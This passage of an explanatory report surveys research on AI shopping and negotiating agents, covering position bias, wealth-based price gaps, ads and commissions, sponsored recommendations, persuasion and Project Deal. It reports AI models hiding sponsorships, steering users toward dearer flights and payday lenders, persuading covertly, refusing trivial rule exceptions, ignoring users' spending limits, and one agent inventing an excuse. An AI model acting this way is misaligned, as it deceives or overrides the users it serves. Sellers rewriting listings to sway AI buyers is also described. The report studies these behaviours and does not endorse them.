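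Researchers measure patience by offering a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) models each option's value as the reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay, and estimates the weights from the choices. It warns that the formulas economists use for people may not fit AI. Copying people's patience would also be a questionable goal. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) points out that people often overweight the near future and discount small rewards more steeply than large ones. An agent as impatient as a typical person would buy the cheap machine for many users who would later regret the electricity bills.

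### What agents buy in a simulated shop

An agent choosing between lotteries can calculate an average, but a request for a good lamp gives it nothing so definite to calculate. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated online shop to test what agents choose when requests are this open. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings for eight kinds of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent saw a screenshot and had to buy one product. Its instructions said that the customer had no particular requirements and that the agent should judge what would suit "a typical person".

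The researchers first checked whether the agents could do easy tasks. The newest models then available nearly always kept to a budget or bought the requested brand. They were less reliable when seven listings were identical and the eighth was slightly better. When one listing was discounted by 1%, GPT-4o failed to choose it 26% of the time, GPT-4.1 9% and Claude Sonnet 4 under 1%. When one listing's rating was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 29%. Some agents apparently hadn't noticed the difference, while others explained it away, for instance by saying they preferred the "standard" price or that the lower one might be a display error.

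For the main experiment, the researchers created 500 versions of the page for each kind of product. They shuffled the products' positions, randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave randomly chosen products a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only 3 remaining" label. Because the labels and positions were random, differences in product quality can't explain their effects on sales.

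They then estimated how much each feature added to a product's score. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224, and multiplying the price by k subtracted 1.623 × ln k. The two cancel out when k = e^(1.224 ÷ 1.623), or about 2.13. So Claude would buy a lamp as often at about $42 in the top row as at $20 in the bottom row. The table gives the price change that would offset each feature.

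| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

All three models tended to choose products with low prices, good ratings and many reviews, as a sensible shopper would. Trusting the shop's own endorsement is also defensible if it reflects quality, though here endorsements were assigned at random. But there is no good reason to pay double for a product because it is in the top row. The models also differed in which columns they favoured: GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth.

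These differences would have changed which products people received. When choosing a fitness watch, Claude bought one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while the other two bought it about 25% of the time. No model ever bought certain brands of stapler. If millions of people gave an agent the same vague request, most of the sales could go to a few products even if their tastes varied.

#### New versions and different prompts

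Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the study, which let the researchers compare the two. The release most often bought a different lamp from the one the preview had favoured. It also bought one Fitbit watch 25 percentage points less often and a Kenmore washing machine 26 points less often. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, but the release favoured the top row. That preference grew between early August and late September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same. A user who had checked the agent's choices in July would have needed to check them again in the autumn, even with no obvious sign that they had changed.

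Telling the agents to ignore position made no reliable difference to Claude or GPT-4.1. It weakened Gemini's preference for the top row but strengthened its preference for the third column. The bias also persisted when the agents received a plain list of products instead of a screenshot, so it doesn't come from how they read the screenshot.

Also telling the agents to prioritise price worked much better than only warning them about the bias. For Claude, a 10% price cut raised the odds of a purchase by 81% with this instruction, up from about 20% without it. The "Overall Pick" label lost most of its influence, though some position bias remained.

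#### Rewriting the product description

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could exploit these habits. They picked one product of each kind at random and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title to appeal to AI buyers. They gave GPT-4.1 the page, the product's real features and every competitor's sales, and told it not to invent anything. They then repeated the same 200 shopping trips with the new title.

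When one of eight sellers rewrote its product's title, the product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically detectable effect, so the average came mostly from a few large gains. In one test, the new title for a mouse pad added the word "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front. Its share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude and a negligible 2.0 with Gemini. The mouse pad itself hadn't changed, so the extra buyers gained nothing. These gains might shrink if all eight sellers rewrote their titles.

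The study has no human comparison group, and people also favour products near the top of a page. Its agents couldn't open a product's own page or reason at length before choosing. The percentages in the table date from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have all had successors since. In Mikaelson and colleagues' lotteries, the order of the options no longer affected GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. That is encouraging, but an agent can calculate the right answer in those lotteries, so it has less reason to rely on position than when it chooses among eight similar lamps.

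### Dearer recommendations for wealthier users

The agents in the simulated shop knew nothing about their customers. Priyanshu and colleagues, writing in September 2026, tested what changes when an agent can read a user's profile or inbox. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five traits: wealthy or struggling financially, senior or entry-level job, good or poor health, stable or disrupted life, and rich or poor neighbourhood. They ran about 325,000 trials across 13 models, three kinds of purchase and several ways of giving the agent access to the user's data.

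In each trial, the agent recommended five options from a catalogue of 200 in response to a request that gave no hint of the user's income, such as "Find me a flight". The researchers defined the gap as

gap = mean recommended price for wealthy users − mean recommended price for poor users,

where both groups make the same requests. The other four differences are balanced between the groups, so they can't explain the gap. The table gives it for some of the models when they could look up the user's full profile.

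| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month | PhD programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid answers |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with enough valid answers, although nobody had told them to consider wealth. The effect came more from recommending expensive options to wealthy users than from recommending cheaper ones to poor users. Recommended flights were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor users than for a user the agent knew nothing about. For insurance, the differences were $172 and $14, and the $14 difference could be due to chance.

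#### When is the gap a failure?

When a request is neutral, we can't tell from the gap alone whether anyone is worse off. Wealthy users got more direct flights and insurance with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does), and many of them might have chosen those themselves. A human travel agent would probably also recommend different tickets to a rich client and a poor one. But plenty of wealthy people are frugal, and someone who lets an agent read their inbox may not expect an email about tax to affect which plane ticket it recommends. To judge the recommendations, the researchers would have needed to know what each user wanted, but the users were invented and had no preferences beyond those in their descriptions.

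This defence doesn't apply when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Everyone has the same catalogue, so a correct agent would recommend the same five flights to every user, whatever their tastes, and the gap between wealthy and poor users would be zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. (The paper's discussion describes the $208 as the excess over the cheapest option, but it is the difference between the two groups.) The agent that recommended the $601 business-class ticket had also been asked for the cheapest flight, and it recommended the $91 ticket when it didn't have access to the user's emails. Agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price, so a user who didn't check the catalogue would have no reason to suspect it.

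The evidence for this plain failure is narrower than the evidence for the gap in general. Priyanshu and colleagues show the cheapest-flight results for only three models, and the gap was just $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had the largest average gap of any model, yet it mostly followed instructions once a user stated a preference. Its remaining $20 gap is still an error, but a small one for a wealthy user.

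Giving a number helped further. When users asked for a flight "under $200", the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that a model may interpret "cheapest" as cheapest for someone like this user, whereas "under $200" means the same for everyone.

#### Hiding data from the agent

Blocking the financial part of the profile removed nearly all of the gap. For flights, the gap fell from $198 to $4 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from $92 to about zero with GPT-5.5. Blocking other parts left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. Blocking employment information raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the financial information then counted for more.

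Users who hide their income can still reveal it through their emails. When agents could see only the subject lines, their choices showed no gap between income levels. When Opus 4.8 could open two of the ten emails, its flight gap was $248, larger than when it had the full profile. The gap fell to $59 when it could read all ten, probably because an agent that can open only two emails picks the financial ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two financial emails first in 97% of such trials. Limiting what an agent can read is therefore not a simple safeguard, since it can widen the gap.

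GPT-5-nano looked up users' financial information but hardly used it when recommending flights. The larger GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had gaps of $74 and $107, so the gap didn't shrink as models became more capable, although the later GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.

These results are much more recent than those from the simulated shop, but several of the models already have successors, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The users were either clearly rich or clearly poor, which probably made their wealth easier to detect than in an ordinary inbox. The agents also had no instruction to ignore it. No seller or provider paid for the more expensive recommendations, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents steer users for profit.

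### Flour for a cent too much

Agents can also follow an instruction too closely. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 Americans and 13 AI models to imagine buying flour for a friend's birthday cake. The friend has said not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this price, 92.3% said they would buy the flour. The models almost always refused. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the extra cent could upset the friend, who might feel the buyer had ignored their instructions.

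The researchers tried ten such situations, each with six degrees of rule-breaking. In one, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) would accept it, since the rule presumably exists to stop customers from returning shirts they damaged. Most models refused because the shirt wasn't in its original condition. People also cared about how far a request broke the rule. Most would deliver food 0.01 miles outside a restaurant's delivery area, but 90.6% would refuse at 15 miles. The models tended to refuse both, although the Gemini models were somewhat more flexible.

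Refusing to pay $10.01 can be reasonable. Ju told MIT Sloan's *4 new studies about agentic AI from the MIT Initiative* that paying an extra cent makes sense for a friend's cake but not necessarily for each item in a huge order by Walmart. Many users will also want a spending limit to be strict, especially if the agent can pay without asking. The study forced a yes or no, but an actual agent could take a few seconds to text the friend and ask whether $10 was a strict limit or a rough idea of the price. If the friend doesn't answer and the shop is about to close, the agent faces the same choice as in the study, and buying the flour, as most people chose to do, seems right.

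Asking a model to reason more did little to make it interpret rules more flexibly. Prompting it to apply an ethical theory mostly produced better-argued refusals. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average difference between GPT-4o mini's refusal rate and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Further training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on people's answers to one situation at a time. Yes-or-no answers alone reduced the average difference between the model's judgements and people's from about 43 points to 29, while just 50 answers with people's reasons reduced it to 16. The trained model bought the flour and said, "It's only a penny more". It also came closer to people's judgements in situations it hadn't trained on, with a difference of 24 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, yes-or-no answers worked slightly better than explanations.

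All 13 models, which also included o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, date from 2024 or 2025 and have since had successors, so their refusal rates may not match those of current agents. A developer also might not want to copy the average person's flexibility, because about one person in thirteen wouldn't pay the extra cent. An agent trained on the majority's answers would slightly overspend for a user in that minority.

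## What happens when the AI's provider or a seller gains from the choice?

In the experiments described so far, nobody earned anything when an agent picked a worse product. But many commercial agents belong to companies that earn more from some choices than others. Knowing the user better doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because an agent that can predict what someone will accept can also predict how far it can steer them. Steering means shifting a person's choice through how the agent selects, ranks or describes the options.

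### How agents earn money

Human agents often take a percentage of the sale, and the best can charge a lot because they are scarce. Copying software costs almost nothing, so Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less pricing power. Agents for high-stakes deals might still be expensive if better results take more computing. Otherwise, providers may give agents away and earn money from ads, as search engines and social media do, or bundle them with phones or delivery services.

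| Source of income | What earns the provider more | What could go wrong for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Users who keep paying | The agent becomes hard to leave, or skimps on computing |
| Commission | Completed sales, especially of products with a high commission | The agent recommends the wrong product, or a purchase when waiting would be better |
| Advertising | Views of ads and clicks on them | The agent draws out a decision or favours advertisers |
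| The provider's own shop | Sales in that shop | The agent leaves out better offers elsewhere |

A subscription comes closest to neutral, since the provider collects the same fee whichever product the user buys. But Wheeler and colleagues' survey suggests that most people would pay little for an agent, so companies combine several kinds of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising alongside subscriptions, business products and usage fees. ChatGPT's ads reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch.

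### A $30 commission

Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a vacuum cleaner, and two suitable ones cost $200 each. Cleaner A would be worth $250 to this user and cleaner B $235, so buying B leaves them $15 worse off than buying A. B's maker pays the agent's provider $30 per sale, and A's maker pays nothing. A provider that considers only this sale will recommend B.

Concern for its reputation might stop the provider from recommending B. Suppose a user who stays brings in another $120 of profit, and a user who notices the steering leaves. Recommending B then loses money only if more than a quarter of users notice ($30 ÷ $120). Few will, because B is a good vacuum cleaner and they never tried A. Those who do notice also need a better agent to switch to, and they gain nothing by leaving if every rival takes the same commission. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that people who switch may be unable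 to take an agent's memory of their preferences with them.

Competition between the sellers could help instead. If A's maker earns $50 on each sale and B's earns $35, A's maker can offer the higher commission, and the user gets the better cleaner. But if A costs more to make and earns its maker only $20, B's maker can offer more, and the user gets the worse one. The product with the bigger profit margin can carry the higher commission, but it may not be the one that suits the user.

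Disclosure gives the user a reason to check. If checking takes 20 minutes and the user values that time at $10, it is worth doing only if they think the chance that the agent picked the wrong cleaner is more than two in three ($10 ÷ $15). Many people would read the notice and buy B anyway. An equal commission on both cleaners would work better, since the provider would no longer gain from recommending B. The provider could also pass $20 of the commission on to the user, who would then be $5 better off with B.

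Users can come out ahead with a free agent funded by commissions. If its bad advice costs them $15 a month, they still save $5 compared with paying $20 a month for an agent. But they can't easily make this comparison, because they don't see how much the bad advice costs them.

### Human advisers on commission

*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compares houses that American estate agents sold for clients with houses the agents sold for themselves. The agents' own houses stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer and sold for about 3.7% more. On a $300,000 house, that is an extra $11,100 for the owner. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price gets only $167 of that, so the agent has little incentive to spend another week showing a client's house.

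Financial advisers have a similar conflict of interest. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent advisers actors who posed as clients with different investment portfolios. Advisers tended to recommend actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Commission may not be the whole explanation, because in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that Canadian advisers mostly invested their own money in the same expensive way. Removing commissions wouldn't correct advisers who believe in their own bad advice, and removing a provider's financial incentive wouldn't correct an AI's mistaken defaults.

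Disclosure can even leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the estimators had fair warning. The estimators allowed for only some of the exaggeration and did worse than without disclosure. Britain went further than requiring disclosure and, from the end of 2012, banned investment advisers from taking commission from the companies whose products they recommended to ordinary savers.

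### Models with a reason to favour a sponsor

An AI is easier to test than a human adviser, because researchers can give it the same request hundreds of times and change only the sponsorship. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models this way as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost about half as much.

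Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows how often five of them did so, along with their results on two other tests. In the first, the user asked to book a particular airline, and the researchers measured how often models that suggested a sponsored alternative didn't say it was sponsored. In the second, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term, very expensive loans.

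| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Left out the sponsorship | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | at least 60% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | at least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

No model did well on everything. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the more expensive flight least often and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever mentioned the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times. When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

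*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test with GPT-3.5 Turbo and varied the site's commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price hardly changed how often the model recommended sponsored flights, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points. The model apparently favored sponsored flights when the user seemed able to afford them, regardless of how much the site would earn. If so, a small commission could influence recommendations as much as a large one.

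These experiments show what models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors, but they don't show that any large assistant has received such instructions. Companies have since released newer models. The exact rates also depend on the grading. When Maier and colleagues had three AI models grade the same 1,000 replies, the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%.

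#### Can instructions prevent it?

A company can tell its assistant to be loyal to customers, but this doesn't always work. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in some cases over 90% of the time.

Users may have more success. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table still cut the open-weight models' rate to 2.4%. The price rule may therefore account for most of the drop,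 and it would help less with a sofa or a pension, where the cheapest option is often the wrong one.

Maier and colleagues doubt that such tricks would help the person in financial trouble, who can't shop around. In their version of that test, the two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials. But they counted any reply containing certain phrases, so a reply that warned against payday loans would also count. They checked 30 replies and estimated that the rate of such errors was below 2%, but 30 is too few to be sure.

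### Do people follow the recommendation?

Nobody bought anything in those tests, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so a person who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column gives the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

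| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

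Ranking sponsored books first had little effect on their share, but persuasion nearly tripled it. The warning and labels lowered the share by an amount that could be due to chance. Only 22.3% of people using the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. The $30 commission would have become unprofitable if one in four people had left, so it would have stayed profitable even if everyone who reported noticing bias had done so.

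All five models in the study were about equally persuasive, and they seldom invented facts. Faint praise for the other books, such as a flat description or a warning that a book might be slow, predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did. Users can't easily spot this kind of steering, because every sentence may be true.

How much the readers lost is less clear. Afterwards, they could keep their book or take $1 instead, and 30% to 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But this test can't detect most losses, because someone steered from a book they value at $8 to one they value at $4 would keep either. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points when people learned which books were sponsored. The study also covered only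 cheap books that readers didn't pay for, and people may be more careful with a mortgage.

It didn't compare the AI with a human salesperson either. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 trials in which AI was about as persuasive as people. Unlike a skilled salesperson, a chatbot is cheap enough for a shop to provide to every visitor.

An agent could also steer a shopper's choice through the questions it asks. For example, an agent that asks a laptop buyer about screen size but never about weight will tend to sell a heavier laptop, even if it follows every answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility with simulated shoppers.

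### What the assistants' owners promise

In February, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its Free and Go plans (OpenAI, 2026). It says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it keeps conversations private from advertisers, and that the more expensive plans will have no ads. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 businesses had advertised. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August.

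OpenAI makes a similar promise in *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, which says that ChatGPT selects products independently and that OpenAI's partnerships don't influence the selection. Earlier, when it launched Instant Checkout, OpenAI said that the fee it collected from merchants had no effect on results. But Fortune (2025) reported that when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each shop had enabled Instant Checkout. A shop could therefore improve its position by enabling a feature that earned OpenAI a fee, even if the size of the fee made no difference.

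The ads seem to be technically separate from the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one language model that interprets the chat and proposes ads, and a separate system that writes the reply. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that advertisers compete in an auction. If OpenAI keeps to this design, its ads resemble Salvi and colleagues' neutral placement more than their persuasive chatbot. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, since they don't see the model's instructions or training.

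Google extended ads to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025. Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers wouldn't influence its answers.

*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a design for ads inside the AI's answer. A platform sets how strongly each advertiser can shape the reply, aiming for the highest total of advertisers' value and users' satisfaction. This rules out very pushy replies, because they annoy users, but the agent can still favour a product that is worse for the user. If only B's maker advertises, for example, this goal favours cleaner B, because the sale is worth at least $30 to the maker and costs the user only $15.

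### The CMA's warnings

In *Agentic AI and consumers*, published in March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns that agents may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. Personalisation could make the steering more effective and harder to see. The CMA also sees a risk that people will defer to agents too readily and may become less able to notice the agents' mistakes.

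Most of this is prediction. The paper reports that businesses now use agents mainly for limited tasks such as customer service, and that early shopping agents generally ask users to confirm. Websites do manipulate online shoppers, and the paper mentions the CMA's action against some that made false claims of urgency. But it cites no case of an AI agent steering a customer, and its example of an agent that might have hidden incentives is hypothetical.

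Later evidence supports the warning about steering better than the warning about over-reliance. Salvi and colleagues showed that chatbots can steer people, and that the chatbots tailored their descriptions to the reader much more often for sponsored books. But in Yonder's survey, most people who used AI when shopping for common financial products checked its advice elsewhere. That could change once agents act as well as advise, because users who never see the alternatives can't compare them with the agent's choice.

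### Sellers who write for AI readers

A seller can influence an agent without paying its provider, because the agent relies on text that sellers write. Some of that text is useful. An agent can't recommend a waterproof jacket if the listing doesn't say it is waterproof. According to TechInformed, OpenAI tells merchants that fuller product data improves how ChatGPT ranks and displays their goods. But sellers can also choose words for their effect on the AI, as with the rewritten mouse pad title, or make false claims.

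In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested which skincare products three models recommended. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A rival could overcome this with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher, or with authoritative-sounding marketing, including made-up clinical evidence. An agent that can't distinguish real evidence from invented evidence gives dishonest sellers an advantage over honest ones.

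When every brand used the same approach, each brand's gain nearly disappeared, falling from 0.802 to 0.007 on the researchers' scale. Brands that didn't take part got no recommendations. Sellers may therefore all pay for this kind of marketing just to stay where they were, and pass the cost on to customers.

### Could agents protect people from manipulation?

Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist many of the tricks that work on people. For example, phone companies profit from customers who misjudge how much they will use their phones and choose the wrong contract. An agent could calculate the cheapest contract from the customer's actual usage. It also doesn't get tired reading many pages of search results, and a countdown clock needn't affect its choice. If enough people used such agents, companies would have less reason to invest in manipulation and more reason to improve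 their products.

Some experiments support this. The agents in Allouah and colleagues' simulated shop were less likely to buy a product labelled "Sponsored". Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents look at more products than human shoppers do and that a low ranking deters them less. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much more an AI shopper would pay for a product because of a seller's message. For headphones, a message about scarcity raised what GPT-4o would pay by only 1.6% of the price.

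But a message that appealed to authority was worth 19.8%. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on screens designed to influence their choices and found them highly susceptible. More reasoning changed which nudges worked best but didn't make the models immune. Agents seem to resist some human weaknesses but to have others of their own, which sellers have a strong incentive to find.

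An agent that resists sellers' pressure tactics, such as countdown clocks, may still follow its provider's instruction to favour a sponsor, as the models on the flight-booking site did. The argument that agents protect users is therefore strongest when the user pays for the agent and can use it at different shops, and weakest when the shop supplies it.

Prices can rise even when the AI is honest. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an AI that knows exactly what each consumer wants and either shortlists the two best products or picks one. The platform and its customers can both gain from either version. But if the platform specialises in premium products and the alternatives elsewhere are poor enough, its sellers can charge more than they could without the AI.

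## What happens when AI agents bargain with each other?

When an agent shops on an ordinary website, the seller has already set the price. If the seller has an agent too, the two can haggle. In the earlier sofa example, the buyer would pay up to $400 and the seller would accept as little as $250, so any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Bargaining determines how they divide the $150 difference, and if it fails, neither gets any of it.

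### Project Deal

Most research on bargaining agents uses imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real ones. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees used Claude agents to buy and sell one another's unwanted belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain, and the agents' instructions came from these interviews. Each person had $100 to spend and later received a gift card for that amount, plus what they earned from sales and minus what they spent. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting their users.

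The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, apologised for replying late and blamed a house move that it seems to have made up. Even so, 46% of the participants Anthropic asked said they would pay for a service like this.

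Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, including the one whose deals counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know how the runs differed or which one counted.

The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when the seller had Opus, and for $2.45 less when the buyer did. These differences are 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05, which is a fairer comparison for an average difference than the median price of $12, of which each is about a fifth. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. In the mixed runs, people also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic assigned the models at random but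 not the trading partners, so some of the price difference may come from finding better opportunities rather than from haggling, though the user benefits either way.

#### Did people notice?

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four runs. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A coin tossed 28 times would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

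Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because 17 out of 28 is also about what we would expect if 60% of people preferred what Opus got them. The fairness ratings are more convincing. These participants could also compare four versions of the same market, whereas an ordinary customer who sells a bike for $38 can't find out that another agent would have got $65.

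The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues using money from their employer. None was a professional dealer looking for weak agents to exploit. Only 52 finished the survey. The price differences are more reliable than the satisfaction figures because they come mainly from random assignment. But they compare only two models from one company, and both models now have successors.

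#### An advantage that cancels out

Any gain the seller makes on price comes from the buyer. The table assumes that the stronger model costs $2 more per trade and that Project Deal's two price effects add together. It shows how much each side gains or loses compared with a trade in which both use the weaker model.

| | Buyer has the weaker model | Buyer has the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has the weaker model | Seller $0, buyer $0 | Seller −$2.45, buyer +$0.45 |
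| Seller has the stronger model | Seller +$0.68, buyer −$2.68 | Seller −$1.77, buyer −$2.23 |

Each side is better off paying for the stronger model whatever the other does, the seller by 68 cents and the buyer by 45 cents. But if both pay, each spends $2 and the price rises by only 23 cents, so both end up worse off than if neither had paid. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that when each designer builds an agent to serve its own principal, the result can be bad for everyone. They propose mediators that change what each designer gains.

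Stronger agents could still be worth paying for if they completed deals that would otherwise fail. Project Deal shows no sign of this for the market as a whole. The real run, in which every agent used Opus, had 186 deals. The other three runs averaged 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. The extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed runs may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

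Other tests find that stronger models get better prices. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had buying and selling agents haggle over real consumer products. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers in that study paid around 2% more when their agents were weaker than the sellers' than when the agents were equally capable. That is far less than in Project Deal, perhaps because a new phone has a well-known price, unlike a broken bike. Some agents also ignored their users' limits, in one case when a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. *AgenticPay* (2026) found large gaps between models, and that the same model could do better in one role than the other.

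### Does it matter how people instruct their agents?

Some Project Deal participants wanted their agent to be nice to their colleagues, while others wanted it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically reliable effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and those higher asking prices accounted for almost all of the difference.

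In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found nearly the reverse. They had people write instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The buyer could get the car from a dealer for $22,000 and the seller could trade it in for $18,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Without a deal, both got nothing. People could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and their bonus rose with the amount their agents won.

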